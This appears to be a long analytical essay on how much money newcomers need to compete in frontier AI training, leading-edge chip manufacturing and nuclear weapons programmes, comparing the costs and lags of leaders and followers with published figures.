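Before a final run, a developer trains trial versions at several sizes, generates artificial training data, tests which ideas work and trains some models it never releases. Denain and Wu estimated what share of three companies' spending on research compute went to final runs.

| Company | Period | Research compute | Share spent on final runs | Implied cost of final runs | Other research compute per dollar of final run |
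|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million | $9.40 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million | $3.40 |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million | $7.10 |

The OpenAI figures come from an earlier Epoch estimate. MiniMax and Z.ai are smaller Chinese developers that listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to disclose their spending on research compute. Denain and Wu matched each company's spending with the models it released about a quarter later. They took the number of operations used to train each model mostly from Epoch's database and converted it to dollars using the ranges for efficiency and rent given above. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times with values drawn at random from those ranges.

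The results are rough, especially for MiniMax. Its video model Hailuo 02 may have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. If Hailuo 02 cost the full $51 million, final runs took nearly half of MiniMax's research compute. Z.ai's total excludes hardware the company owns, so its true share is probably lower than 12.3%. For reinforcement learning, the article's main text assumes that chips run at 5% to 20% of top speed, but its appendix assumes 1% to 10%. This difference could change the estimated cost of that stage by a factor of two or more.

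Still, the experiments appear to be the larger fixed cost. A developer that spends $140 million on final runs would spend about $1.5 billion on research compute at OpenAI's ratio and $620 million at MiniMax's. A follower can choose a lower ratio if the leaders' work has shown which ideas succeed. MiniMax's lower ratio fits that explanation, but Z.ai was also a follower and its ratio is close to OpenAI's.

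Compute is only part of the budget. Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's 2025 expenses at $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for research compute and $2.7 billion for running models for customers. Research compute was 59% of Anthropic's spending and 51% of MiniMax's, excluding the cost of running models for customers. If a developer's final runs cost $140 million, OpenAI's ratio of experiments to final runs and Anthropic's research compute share imply a yearly budget of about $2.5 billion. MiniMax's figures imply $1.2 billion.

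OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. The group with $500 million has 1% of that. It could pay for the 10²⁶ run and have $360 million left for everything else, or about $2.60 for each dollar spent on the final run. MiniMax spent $3.40 on other research compute alone for each dollar it spent on final training.

### Leaders that train with less

Final runs at the frontier are smaller than many outsiders assumed. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶ operations. On the assumptions above, most of them cost less than $140 million each to train.

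IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, summarises further details from Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic founder. He said that some of the models used far less than 10²⁶ FLOPs and that much of the recent gain in ability came from better algorithms. He believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, though he has no access to their data.

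Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, thinks that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, were probably exceptions and used more. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, it would have cost about $420 million on the same assumptions. Nesov guesses that methods discovered since then would cut the cost of an equal model to about a third.

If Kaplan and McCandlish are right, a small group needs less money for the final run but more knowledge. Anthropic's spending on compute reportedly rose to about $6 billion a quarter by mid-2026, so a $140 million run would use about 2% of that. Most of the rest pays for serving customers and for the research that makes a run that cheap possible. A newcomer without Anthropic's methods would need a larger run to get the same model.

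### How far followers trail

Followers have stayed closer to the leaders than the difference in budgets would suggest. Many followers release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, so outsiders can compare these models with the leaders' closed ones. Epoch AI compares them using an index that combines many tests. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 tests and separates those with public questions from those with private ones. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, and an October 2026 study listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* both measure hacking ability. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, took the leading closed models at the start of each period and counted the months until an open model matched them.

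| Measured by | Ability | How far open models trail |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Index of many tests | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8 to 10 months |
| AISI, 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Furniture assembly from photos | About 7 months |
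| Cloutier and colleagues, August 2026 | Computer work such as coding and web research | 4.8 and 6 months to match two closed models |

The longer figures are probably more accurate for real work. Developers can train on tasks that closely resemble a public test, which raises a model's score more than its ability. Cloutier and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, outscored Anthropic's Fable 5 on their tests, but they still prefer Fable for their own work. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

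Release dates also make followers look closer to the leader than they are. If Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, as Cloutier and colleagues suppose, 114 days passed before it released Fable. Followers hold models back too, but usually for less time.

It is less clear whether the lag is shrinking. Cloutier and colleagues report that open models took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model, and 4.8 and 6 months to match the two leading models of the next period. They see the time halving with each period, but their trend covers only three periods, and they chose the models and tests that define each one. AISI also found that the lag had narrowed, from an earlier 6 to 10 months. But *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap was smallest around January 2025, and Epoch put the average lag of open models at 3 months in October 2025 and 4 months in May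 2026.

Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in May 2026 that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that ten weeks later Moonshot released a model that rivalled the American leaders on important tests. Epoch estimated in October that the gap in hacking was 6 to 7 months, still within Amodei's range, so strong general test scores may overstate a follower's progress in a particular skill.

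Followers reach these levels with small final runs. Epoch lists Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, at 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 6.6 × 10²⁵, though it marks the GPT-5 figure as speculative. At $2 a chip-hour, the Kimi run would cost $8 million and the GPT-5 run $92 million. Kimi scored 148 on Epoch's index and GPT-5 scored 150, so a follower nearly matched a leader's model after about six months, with a final run a ninth to a twelfth of the size.

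### Learning from the leader

AI followers seem to save much more on the final training run than Mansfield's imitators, who saved an average of one-third. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether such savings can make up for having about a tenth of the leader's compute, as many Chinese and open-weight developers did. Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

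One way followers save is by copying ideas, which spread as researchers gossip and change employers. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several developers built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, some with several times less training compute. But followers still need a new training run to use a copied idea, which may take three months while the leader makes further progress. Leaders also copy followers, especially when the followers publish their models.

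Some copied ideas work less well at small scale. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a design cuts compute by 10% in a tiny run and by 75% in a run 100,000 times as large. If many discoveries are like this, a follower that copies a leader's recipe at a smaller scale gets only part of its benefit.

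The largest saving probably comes from distillation, in which a developer has a strong model answer many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic accused MiniMax, Moonshot and DeepSeek of doing this with Claude, and counted more than 13 million exchanges from MiniMax. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens (fragments of words). By comparison, about 4 billion are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 model into a smaller one.

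Distillation transfers less ability to smaller models. DeepSeek distilled R1, which uses 37 billion parameters at a time, into smaller versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. On a test of graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5%, a copy with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. On an easier mathematics test, the smallest copy scored 83.9%, against 97.3% for R1. A small group that needs only one narrow skill can therefore save far more than one that needs a broad copy.

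Epoch's evidence suggests that distillation cuts the compute needed for broad ability by a factor of several. The open model Olmo 3 beat other models of its size with a sixth of the training data, partly through distillation. OpenAI's small models probably have several times fewer parameters than the originals, and people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to its mini version only 56% of the time. Epoch guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold gap in compute without closing it, but calls its evidence patchy. Reinforcement learning limits the reduction, because a model seems to need its own trial and error as well as another model's answers.

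Distillation also depends on the leader, which can block accounts or sell its best model only to chosen customers. A follower that relies on distillation can follow the leader at low cost but cannot overtake it.

### Cheaper copies of old models

A dollar of training becomes about four times as effective each year, so a model that costs $140 million to train today would cost $34 million next year and $8.5 million the year after. Similarly, Epoch found that models small enough to run on a home graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year or less. A small group can therefore eventually afford any fixed level of ability.

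The leader also benefits from greater efficiency. If it keeps spending $140 million on a run, next year's run will do what would have cost about $560 million this year. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown distinguish between an access effect, which lets more people afford a given capability, and a performance effect, which gives those who already spend the most a better model for the same money. Because leaders also raise their budgets, their lead can last even while the cost of reaching last year's level falls sharply for everyone, as we would expect in a market with endogenous sunk costs.

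How much the small group loses depends on what it wants the model for. In October 2026 Epoch reported that Z.ai's GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, turned security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at about $1,000 each. An attacker with an older model can do harm as long as the defender is slow, and a hospital that wants help with paperwork doesn't need the best model. A group that competes to discover a drug first, or to do AI research fastest, may get nothing from a model that is seven months old.

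### Chips that money may not buy

The cost estimates so far assume that a developer can rent as many chips as it can pay for. Chinese companies cannot, because American export controls restrict the sale of advanced AI chips to them and Chinese factories are behind in making such chips, though some companies smuggle chips or rent them abroad. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, built with Chinese chips, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest data centre, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

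Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, says that the US has nine times as much AI compute as China, and considers this more important than a few months' lead in research. As AI systems do more of the research, extra compute provides more AI researchers, who can run more experiments at once. A seven-month lag could then widen even if the compute ratio stayed at nine to one. Tang Jie, the chief executive of Z.ai, has said that the gap may already be widening, though the tests described above mostly show it steady or narrowing.

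Controls on the size of training runs look weaker since Kaplan's disclosure. A 10²⁵ run takes about 3,200 chips for 90 days and costs $14 million, and its cluster is much easier to hide than one of 32,000 chips. backslashN worried that this undermines proposals for international agreements based on monitoring large clusters. Nesov replied that it depends on how much compute dangerous abilities require, and he still guessed that a model at Fable 5.0's level would take 10²⁶ with the newest methods. McCandlish says a regulatory threshold of 10²⁶ misses some capable models, and Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ since June 2026.

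### What a company gets back if it gives up

Chips and buildings are fixed costs, but a developer that stops competing can recover much of what it paid for them. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year, a price that Epoch thinks may include a large premium. xAI is still competing, since it plans to expand Colossus 2 to the equivalent of 1.4 million H100s, but the deal shows that a developer can rent a data centre built for its own models to another developer.

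The experiments and the final run are sunk costs. A model loses much of its value once a better one appears, and Cloutier and colleagues calculate that OpenAI and Anthropic together released a new model every 51 days on average in the latest period. MiniMax earned $53 million in the first nine months of 2025 and spent $314 million, and it could not recover the difference by selling its older models. A newcomer that rents its chips can stop renting at any time, so it risks roughly what it has spent on research and staff so far.

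### A national laboratory's first budget

A government that wants its own AI laboratory must decide how much to commit at the start. Europe faces this choice because Epoch counts the French company Mistral AI among the developers with relatively little compute.

The argument that an entrant needs billions of dollars from the first day starts from a yearly budget of $1.2 billion to $2.5 billion for a developer whose final training uses as much compute as one 10²⁶-FLOP run. The entrant would have to rent chips in a market where leaders are signing contracts years ahead. Epoch calculated that if the two largest developers had 20% of the world's AI compute and grew a third faster than the total, they would hold about 80% within five years, leaving less for anyone who waits. Talent is also expensive, with junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earning about $350,000 a year, roughly twice as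 much as at DeepSeek after adjusting for price differences. Epoch thinks a laboratory with a tenth of the leaders' compute would probably never catch up through cleverness alone.

The case for starting smaller rests on companies that did, such as MiniMax and Z.ai. Annualized from the periods they disclosed, their spending was about $420 million and $620 million respectively, including staff and customer service. Z.ai's GLM-5.1, from April 2026, scored the same on Epoch's index as GPT-5 had eight months earlier. A new team cannot usefully spend billions before it has learned to run experiments, and each year it waits cuts the cost of reaching a given level of performance to about a quarter. The team can begin by training an open-weight model further instead of building one from scratch.

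Anthropic's finances give some support to both sides. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports from the company's stock-market filing that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, so investors have covered only about $10 billion of its spending and customers have paid for the rest. A national laboratory could hope to grow the same way only if its models are good enough to sell, and a model several months behind competes with open-weight models that are free to download.

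Much of the disagreement stems from different goals. Suppose a laboratory starts with $400 million a year and the leaders' spending triples every year, as OpenAI's was due to do in 2026. To keep pace, the laboratory needs $1.2 billion in its second year and $3.6 billion in its third, so starting small delays billion-dollar budgets by only a year. If the government instead wants a model under its own control that is perhaps eight months behind the leaders' models, a constant budget of a few hundred million dollars a year might be enough, because the cost of reaching any given level of capability keeps falling. This plan fails if the leaders' use of AI in their own research widens the lag faster than efficiency gains lower the cost. Sytsma's finding that early help works best favours an early start under either plan.

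### Renting a model

Most users don't need to train a model. They can send requests to a developer's model over the internet and pay for each one, at the same rate whether they spend a few dollars or a few million. This nearly eliminates the minimum scale, so a group with 1% of its rival's budget can buy 1% as much work from the same model.

The price customers pay includes a share of the developer's fixed costs. By Epoch's figures, Anthropic expected revenue of $4.5 billion in 2025 and spent $2.7 billion on the compute that served its customers, so customers paid $1.67 for each dollar of that compute. A group that spends $1 million a year therefore contributes about $400,000 to research, salaries and profit, far less than the $1.2 billion it would need for a laboratory. A group that doesn't need the best model can pay even less for an open-weight one. Raffi Krikorian of Mozilla told Axios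 that cheaper models can do many routine tasks for as little as a fiftieth of the price.

But a group can rent only what a developer chooses to sell. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's article, Anthropic's charts include three internal models from August, September and November 2026 that the company had not released by early December. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the best model customers could rent. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already published data on an unreleased OpenAI model, also from November.

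Anthropic and OpenAI can use their newest models in their research before anyone else has access. McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the work on algorithms, even if training runs don't grow much. A rival that rents an older model for its research would then fall further behind with each generation, however little it pays.

A group that rents access to a model also has less control over it than one with its own copy. The developer can raise the price, withdraw the model or refuse the customer, whereas a group that has downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it as long as it has chips to run it.

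## Chip factories

A small AI laboratory can rent the same chips as its rivals, but a company or country that wants to make those chips needs a leading-edge fab, a factory that uses the most advanced manufacturing process. In 2026 that means the 2-nanometre generation, a label that no longer refers to the size of a transistor part.

### The smallest complete line

A fab builds chips on wafers, discs of silicon 30 centimetres across. Machines coat each wafer, print a pattern on it, etch the pattern into the surface, then clean and measure the result, repeating this cycle for dozens of layers. A leading-edge wafer goes through about a thousand steps over several months. Few of the machines can substitute for one another, so even a fab that makes one wafer a month needs nearly the whole range. If it needs one each of 100 kinds of machine, not counting those that print patterns, and they cost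 $10 million each on average, it must spend $1 billion on them before it finishes its first wafer.

Lithography machines print a chip's layers. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines, which cost roughly $200 million each, or close to $400 million for the newest type. Older, cheaper machines print the coarser layers. Some of them, called immersion machines, shine light through a film of water, and the simplest use no water.

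Suppose an EUV machine exposes an average of 120 wafers an hour after allowing for downtime, or 86,400 in a 30-day month. If each wafer needs 20 EUV layers, one machine can serve 4,320 wafers a month. Suppose also that the older immersion and dry machines each average 200 wafers an hour, and that each wafer needs 40 immersion layers and 25 dry ones. One immersion machine then serves 3,600 wafers a month and one dry machine serves 5,760. At prices of $220 million for an EUV machine, $80 million for an immersion machine and $25 million for a dry one, the machines a fab needs and their costs are as follows.

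| Wafers a month | EUV machines | Immersion machines | Dry machines | Cost of all three kinds | Cost per wafer of monthly output, relative to the largest fab |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 | $325 million | 4.2 times |
| 3,600 | 1 | 1 | 1 | $325 million | 1.17 times |
| 6,000 | 2 | 2 | 2 | $650 million | 1.40 times |
| 25,000 | 6 | 7 | 5 | $2.0 billion | 1.04 times |
| 86,400 | 20 | 24 | 15 | $6.7 billion | 1 |

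Only the largest fab in the table keeps every machine fully busy, but a fab of 25,000 wafers a month pays just 4% more per wafer. If every fab keeps one spare machine of each kind, that gap widens to 15%, and the fab of 3,600 wafers pays 2.2 times as much per wafer as the largest one.

On these assumptions, machine balancing matters little above a few tens of thousands of wafers a month. That is still a large minimum, but it does not explain why the leading companies run several fabs of that size.

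### The process before the factory

A company must develop its manufacturing process before a fab can use it, and the cost of doing so, like the cost of designing a chip, does not depend on output. METI, Japan's industry ministry, expects the 2-nanometre generation at Rapidus, a new Japanese chipmaker, to require about 2.6 trillion yen of research and development and about 1.6 trillion yen of investment in production ($16 billion and $10 billion at the April 2026 exchange rate). Research and development is about 62% of the total, even though Rapidus starts from technology that it licensed from IBM.

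Rapidus plans to make 6,000 wafers a month at first and about 25,000 a month one year later, according to Wang of the trade newspaper DIGITIMES. If it made 25,000 a month for five years, its research would cost about $11,000 per wafer. A rival that spent the same on research but made 100,000 wafers a month would pay about $2,700 per wafer. Press reports have put the price of a 2-nanometre wafer from TSMC, the Taiwanese industry leader, at around $30,000, so the difference would be more than a quarter of the price. An established producer can also spread its research costs over a longer period. TSMC, for example, still sells wafers made on processes it introduced more than a decade ago.

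Practice also lowers costs. A new process at first turns out many faulty chips, and engineers find the causes by studying the wafers they have made, so a fab with more wafers can learn faster. Intel reported in its *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments* (2026) that output on its newest process, 18A, rose by more than 50% in the second quarter of 2026. The cost of the main version of its Panther Lake laptop processor, which is made on 18A, fell by about half in the first six months of the year. Intel attributed its lower wafer costs to a higher share of working chips, faster production and greater factory scale, but did not separate their effects. A small fab could also achieve some of the gains in working chips and production speed, but more slowly.

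### Prices of recent fabs

Companies announce the cost of their fabs more readily than the output, and the totals cover different things. Three plans state both.

| Plan | Process | Planned outlay | Planned wafers a month | Outlay per wafer of monthly output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, three phases in Tainan, Taiwan (2018) | 5 nm | About $17 billion | Over 83,000 | About $200,000 |
| TSMC, first two fabs in Arizona (2022) | 4 nm and 3 nm | About $40 billion | Over 50,000 | About $800,000 |
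| Rapidus, production investment only | 2 nm | About $10 billion | About 25,000 | About $400,000 |

The smallest plan is not the most expensive per wafer. TSMC's cost per wafer quadrupled between Tainan and Arizona, partly because building in the United States costs more and partly because newer processes need more expensive machines. The cost per wafer depends at least as much on where and when a company builds as on how much it builds. Scale matters more for research spending, which the table does not include.

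Most companies and many governments cannot afford the total investment. TSMC raised its planned investment in Arizona to $165 billion in March 2025, to pay for six fabs, two plants that package finished chips and a research centre. Samsung planned to spend more than $37 billion in Texas, mainly in the town of Taylor. That project was short of customers until July 2025, when Samsung signed a $16.5 billion contract with a buyer that Elon Musk identified as Tesla. Intel (2025) reported that Fab 52 in Arizona, which makes 18A wafers, was fully operational. It is the fifth high-volume fab on its site and is part of an American expansion costing more than $100 billion.

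A group with $500 million could buy two EUV machines and would have nothing left for the building.

### From over twenty firms to three

By most industry counts, more than twenty companies made chips on the most advanced process around 2001, which was then 130 nanometres. At the end of 2026, three companies produce at the leading edge. TSMC and Samsung are making 2-nanometre chips, according to Faisal (2026), *Rapidus Delays Mass Production of High-End AI Chips to 2028*, and Intel has its 18A process in volume production.

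Most of the other chipmakers stopped paying for the next generation of manufacturing technology and kept selling chips made with older technology, rather than going bankrupt. In 2014 IBM agreed to pay the contract manufacturer GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion to take over IBM's loss-making chip factories. GlobalFoundries itself stopped developing a 7-nanometre process in 2018. Both companies had mastered earlier generations, so experience was not enough to justify the next round of spending. Sutton's theory predicts this pattern where research is an endogenous sunk cost.

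Japan lost the most ground, with its companies' share of the world's chip sales falling from 50.3% in 1988 to 10.0% in 2019, according to *日本Rapidus獲政府2.3兆日圓力挺 挑戰2奈米晶片盼重振半導體榮光* (吳, 2026). By then, the memory chip maker Kioxia was the only Japanese firm among the ten largest chipmakers. 吳 reports that the decline is commonly attributed to both a 1986 trade agreement with the United States and a change in how the industry worked. Japanese companies designed and made their own chips, while elsewhere some firms came to specialise in design and others in manufacturing. The sales figures cover all kinds of chips, so they show the decline of a national industry, not the number of firms at the leading edge.

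### Intel and the missing customer

Intel long made chips only for its own products, and it was once large enough to lead the industry that way. In July 2025 it warned that this might no longer be possible. It said 14A, its next process after 18A, would need a "significant external customer", according to *Intel*, a report in the trade publication CRN. Without one, it might be uneconomical to develop 14A or later processes, and Intel might pause or abandon them. Chief executive Lip-Bu Tan told employees in *Steps in the right direction* that spending on 14A would follow confirmed customer commitments, and that there would be "no more blank checks".

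Intel raised money before it had any such customer. The US government bought a stake of roughly 10% for $8.9 billion, SoftBank invested $2 billion and Nvidia agreed to invest $5 billion, according to Particle News' *Intel returns to profit as cost cuts and new backers lift Q3*. In October 2026 Intel completed a further share sale of $23 billion.

By then Intel had already told investors, in July 2026, that it had fully committed to producing 14A in high volume from 2028, citing encouraging progress with outside customers and higher demand for its own products. The second reason is easier to check. *Intel's Q3'26 financial results* (Blackwood, 2026) reports that Intel's sales of chips for data centres and AI rose by 78% in a year to $7.3 billion in the third quarter. Intel's manufacturing arm had revenue of $5.8 billion in the second quarter, of which $293 million (5%) came from outside customers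 and the rest from Intel's own product divisions.

Intel announced its first outside customer for the 18A family on 18 November 2026 but did not name it. The customer will use 18A-P, an improved version of the current process (Stan, 2026, *Intel signs its first outside 18A customer*). The Japanese chip designer Socionext had already said in August that it would use 18A-P, and Intel did not explain how the new deal differed from Socionext's. Neither deal concerns 14A, and in Intel's October results Blackwood found no new outside customer for large volumes of 14A.

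Intel went ahead without publicly meeting its own condition. The warning may have been partly a way to press customers and governments for support, but its economic reasoning still holds. A process needs enough wafer volume to cover its cost, and orders from Intel's own product divisions count as much as orders from outside customers. When demand for server chips surged, Intel's own orders made up more of the missing volume.

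That volume has not yet made Intel's manufacturing profitable. The manufacturing arm lost $2.1 billion in the second quarter and $1.9 billion in the third (Hsiao, 2026, *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss*). The size of these losses depends partly on the prices that Intel's divisions pay each other, but one quarter's loss is about four times the total assets of the group with $500 million. Intel could bear the losses because its product divisions made money, whereas a newcomer with no products of its own has no such profits to cover them.

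### Rapidus, an entry from nothing

Eight Japanese companies, including Toyota, Sony and SoftBank, founded Rapidus in 2022 to make 2-nanometre chips in Hokkaido. *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026) describes it as the first new leading-edge chipmaker in decades.

The Japanese state carries most of the risk in Rapidus. *Japan to Provide Rapidus 631.5 B. Yen in Additional Aid* puts cumulative state support at up to 2.454 trillion yen, or about $15 billion, by April 2026. Private companies invested 167.6 billion yen in a funding round that closed two months earlier, and a government agency invested 100 billion (Rapidus, 2026). The state has committed nearly fifteen yen for every yen from companies in that round. METI, the economy ministry, hopes that private investors will eventually supply about 1 trillion yen in shares and more than 2 trillion in loans, with the help of state guarantees.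 In October the ministry planned to invest another 400 billion yen over three years (Tuoi Tre News, *Japan govt to invest 400bn yen more in Rapidus*, 2026).

Rapidus's estimated cost has also risen, from about 5 trillion yen to 7 trillion by November 2025, according to Kyodo News' *Japanese government to invest 100 bil. yen in chipmaker Rapidus* (2025). In METI's breakdown, the 2-nanometre generation takes a little over 4 trillion yen, and later generations, starting with 1.4 nanometres, take at least 3 trillion more. Rapidus does not expect positive operating cash flow until fiscal 2029, so it must start paying for its second product before the first has covered its costs.

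Rapidus switched on its first 2-nanometre transistors in July 2025, about three years after its founding. A processor also needs fast memory called SRAM. Each SRAM cell usually has six transistors that must match closely, and one chip may hold hundreds of millions of cells. Shilov (2026) wrote in November, in *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node*, that Rapidus had working transistors but was finding memory cells considerably harder to make.

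On 3 December 2026 Rapidus postponed part of its production. It had planned to offer all chip designers the same process, but prospective customers kept raising their technical requirements as AI advanced, according to 凤凰网's *日本Rapidus因AI拉高客户要求推迟尖端芯片量产* (2026). Standard chips for uses such as cars and robots should still enter production between October 2027 and March 2028. The more complex chips for AI data centres, which Faisal expects to bring most of the large orders, will follow in fiscal 2028 or later.

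The delay shows how a fixed plan fails when the minimum needed to compete keeps rising. TSMC reached stable mass production of 2-nanometre chips in the summer of 2026, so it will have had about two years of practice when Rapidus starts making its most valuable chips. Intel plans to be producing the next generation by then.

METI forecasts that world supply of 2-nanometre chips will fall 10% to 30% short of demand in fiscal 2030, which would leave room for a late and expensive producer such as Rapidus. The company also aims at smaller customers, promising quick delivery and machines that process wafers one at a time, where other fabs handle some steps in batches. In July 2026 it had 60 potential customers but no committed buyer of large volumes. If the shortage ends early, those customers can return to a supplier with lower costs and a longer track record.

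After four years and about $15 billion in state support, Rapidus had not started commercial production, and it is still unclear whether it will succeed.

### A factory on half-inch wafers

Another Japanese project tried to lower the minimum efficient scale itself. Shiro Hara and colleagues at AIST, a national research institute, designed the "minimal fab", with machines about 30 centimetres wide and chest-high. Its wafers are half an inch (12.5 millimetres) across, 1/576 the area of a standard wafer, so each holds about one chip of ordinary size.

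The small wafer makes other savings possible. Wafers travel between machines in sealed capsules, so the fab doesn't need the huge clean room that a normal fab uses to keep out dust. A lithography machine with tiny moving mirrors writes the pattern directly on the wafer, which removes the cost of masks, the plates that normally carry the pattern. The designers aimed for a complete line at about 500 million yen, roughly a thousandth of what a large fab cost when they began.

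The minimal fab idea worked for simple chips. The project's partners built and sold machines, and researchers used them to make working transistors and small circuits. The features on these chips were between about half a micrometre and one micrometre wide, like those on leading chips of the late 1980s and early 1990s. The project avoided a large, indivisible investment by using techniques that still work in small machines. A minimal fab can suit a laboratory that needs a few sensors quickly or a manufacturer that needs a hundred copies of an old part. It cannot make a modern processor, because printing 2-nanometre patterns takes EUV light. ASML's machines make that light by firing a powerful laser at tens of thousands of droplets of molten tin a second, and nobody has built a cheap, small version of them.

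### Using someone else's factory

Most companies that sell advanced chips do not own a factory. TSMC opened in 1987 to manufacture other firms' designs, and companies such as Nvidia design chips and pay TSMC to make them. AMD once made its own processors, but it spun off its factories in 2009 and is now a TSMC customer. A designer that buys 1,000 wafers a month can use machines built for far larger volumes because other customers' orders fill the remaining capacity.

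The designer still has its own fixed costs. Besides paying engineers, it must buy a set of masks for each design, which can cost tens of millions of dollars for the most advanced chips. If a set costs $20 million, a designer that sells 100,000 chips pays $200 per chip for masks, while a rival that sells 10 million pays $2.

Several designers can share one set of masks. MOSIS, an American service that began in 1981, collected designs from universities and small firms and put them side by side on the same wafers. Contract manufacturers now offer similar runs. Lithography machines print a wafer in rectangles of up to 26 by 33 millimetres, so about 40 designs of 20 square millimetres fit in one rectangle. Each designer then pays $500,000 of the $20 million, and each wafer yields about 65 copies of every design.

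When 40 designers share a set of masks, each gets enough chips for testing but too few to sell in quantity. Suppose one of them wants far more chips than the others and must pay for the extra wafers alone, at $30,000 each. Each of its chips costs about $460 in wafers on the shared masks, but about $12 on masks of its own, which print 40 copies of its design in the same area. Its own masks cost an extra $19.5 million, which the saving on wafers covers after about 43,000 chips. Shared wafers therefore lower the cost of testing whether a design works, but not the cost of large-scale production.

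Customers of a contract manufacturer also have no control over how much it builds or whom it serves first. Intel told investors in July 2026 that the industry faced one of the most severe shortages in its history, in advanced wafers as well as memory. In a shortage, a customer's priority matters more than the listed price. Suppose customers order 100 units, the manufacturer can supply 80, and contracts guarantee the largest customers all 70 units they ordered. The small customers then get 10 of the 30 units they ordered. If the manufacturer cut every order by the same percentage, they would get 24.

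The largest customers also tend to get a new process first. For example, TSMC's first stable production of 2-nanometre chips was for Apple. A government can cut off a customer's access entirely. In 2020, after the United States tightened its export rules, TSMC stopped taking new orders from Huawei, which had been one of its biggest customers. Huawei had excellent designs for phone processors but could no longer get the newest ones made.

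## Nuclear programmes and other megaprojects

The first nuclear weapons cost so much that only the largest economies seemed able to afford them. South Africa later built six for 1–2% of that cost. Its programme is one of the best-documented small versions of a large project, although it achieved much less than the original.

### Weapons on a small budget

America's wartime Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*, this was five times the original estimate, and the project employed nearly one in every thousand Americans at its peak. Brookings, an American research institute, puts spending up to August 1945 at $21.6 billion in 1996 dollars. The yearly cost peaked at 0.4% of American output, according to Stine's (2009) report to Congress, *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy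 Technology R&D Programs*.

Stumpf (1995), who headed South Africa's Atomic Energy Corporation, put the total cost of the country's nuclear programme at less than 680 million rand over ten years. He converted this to about $200 million at the 1995 exchange rate. The rand had lost more than half its value against the dollar since the early 1980s, so the sum was closer to $400 million at the exchange rates when the money was spent.

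Britain's programme lies between the two. When Winston Churchill returned to office in 1951, he found that the previous government had spent nearly £100 million on an atomic bomb without disclosing the sum to Parliament.

| Programme | Published cost | Approximate share of national output in those years |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1942–1945 | $2 billion | 0.24% |
| Britain, 1947–1951 | Nearly £100 million | 0.16% |
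| South Africa, 1980s | Under 680 million rand | 0.05% |

South Africa therefore spent less than the United States had, both in total and as a share of income. If the cost had been the same for every country, South Africa's share would have been many times larger.

The Institute for Science and International Security reports that the organisation that made South Africa's weapons employed about 100 people in the early 1980s and 300 by 1989, while its yearly budget grew from 10 million rand to between 20 and 25 million. Even nine years at 25 million would account for only a third of Stumpf's total. Most of the rest presumably paid for producing the nuclear material, which also took more than four-fifths of the Manhattan Project's budget. South Africa had a civilian nuclear industry before it had a weapons programme, and it sent staff to Europe and the United States for training in the 1950s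 and 1960s. A country without that background would also have to pay for things that Stumpf's total leaves out.

### Why the later programmes cost less

The Manhattan Project's managers spent extra money to finish sooner. They funded several approaches at once because they did not know which would succeed and feared that Germany would build a bomb first. South Africa took more than a decade and could concentrate on one approach. Like any follower, it also saved money by knowing from the start that such weapons worked.

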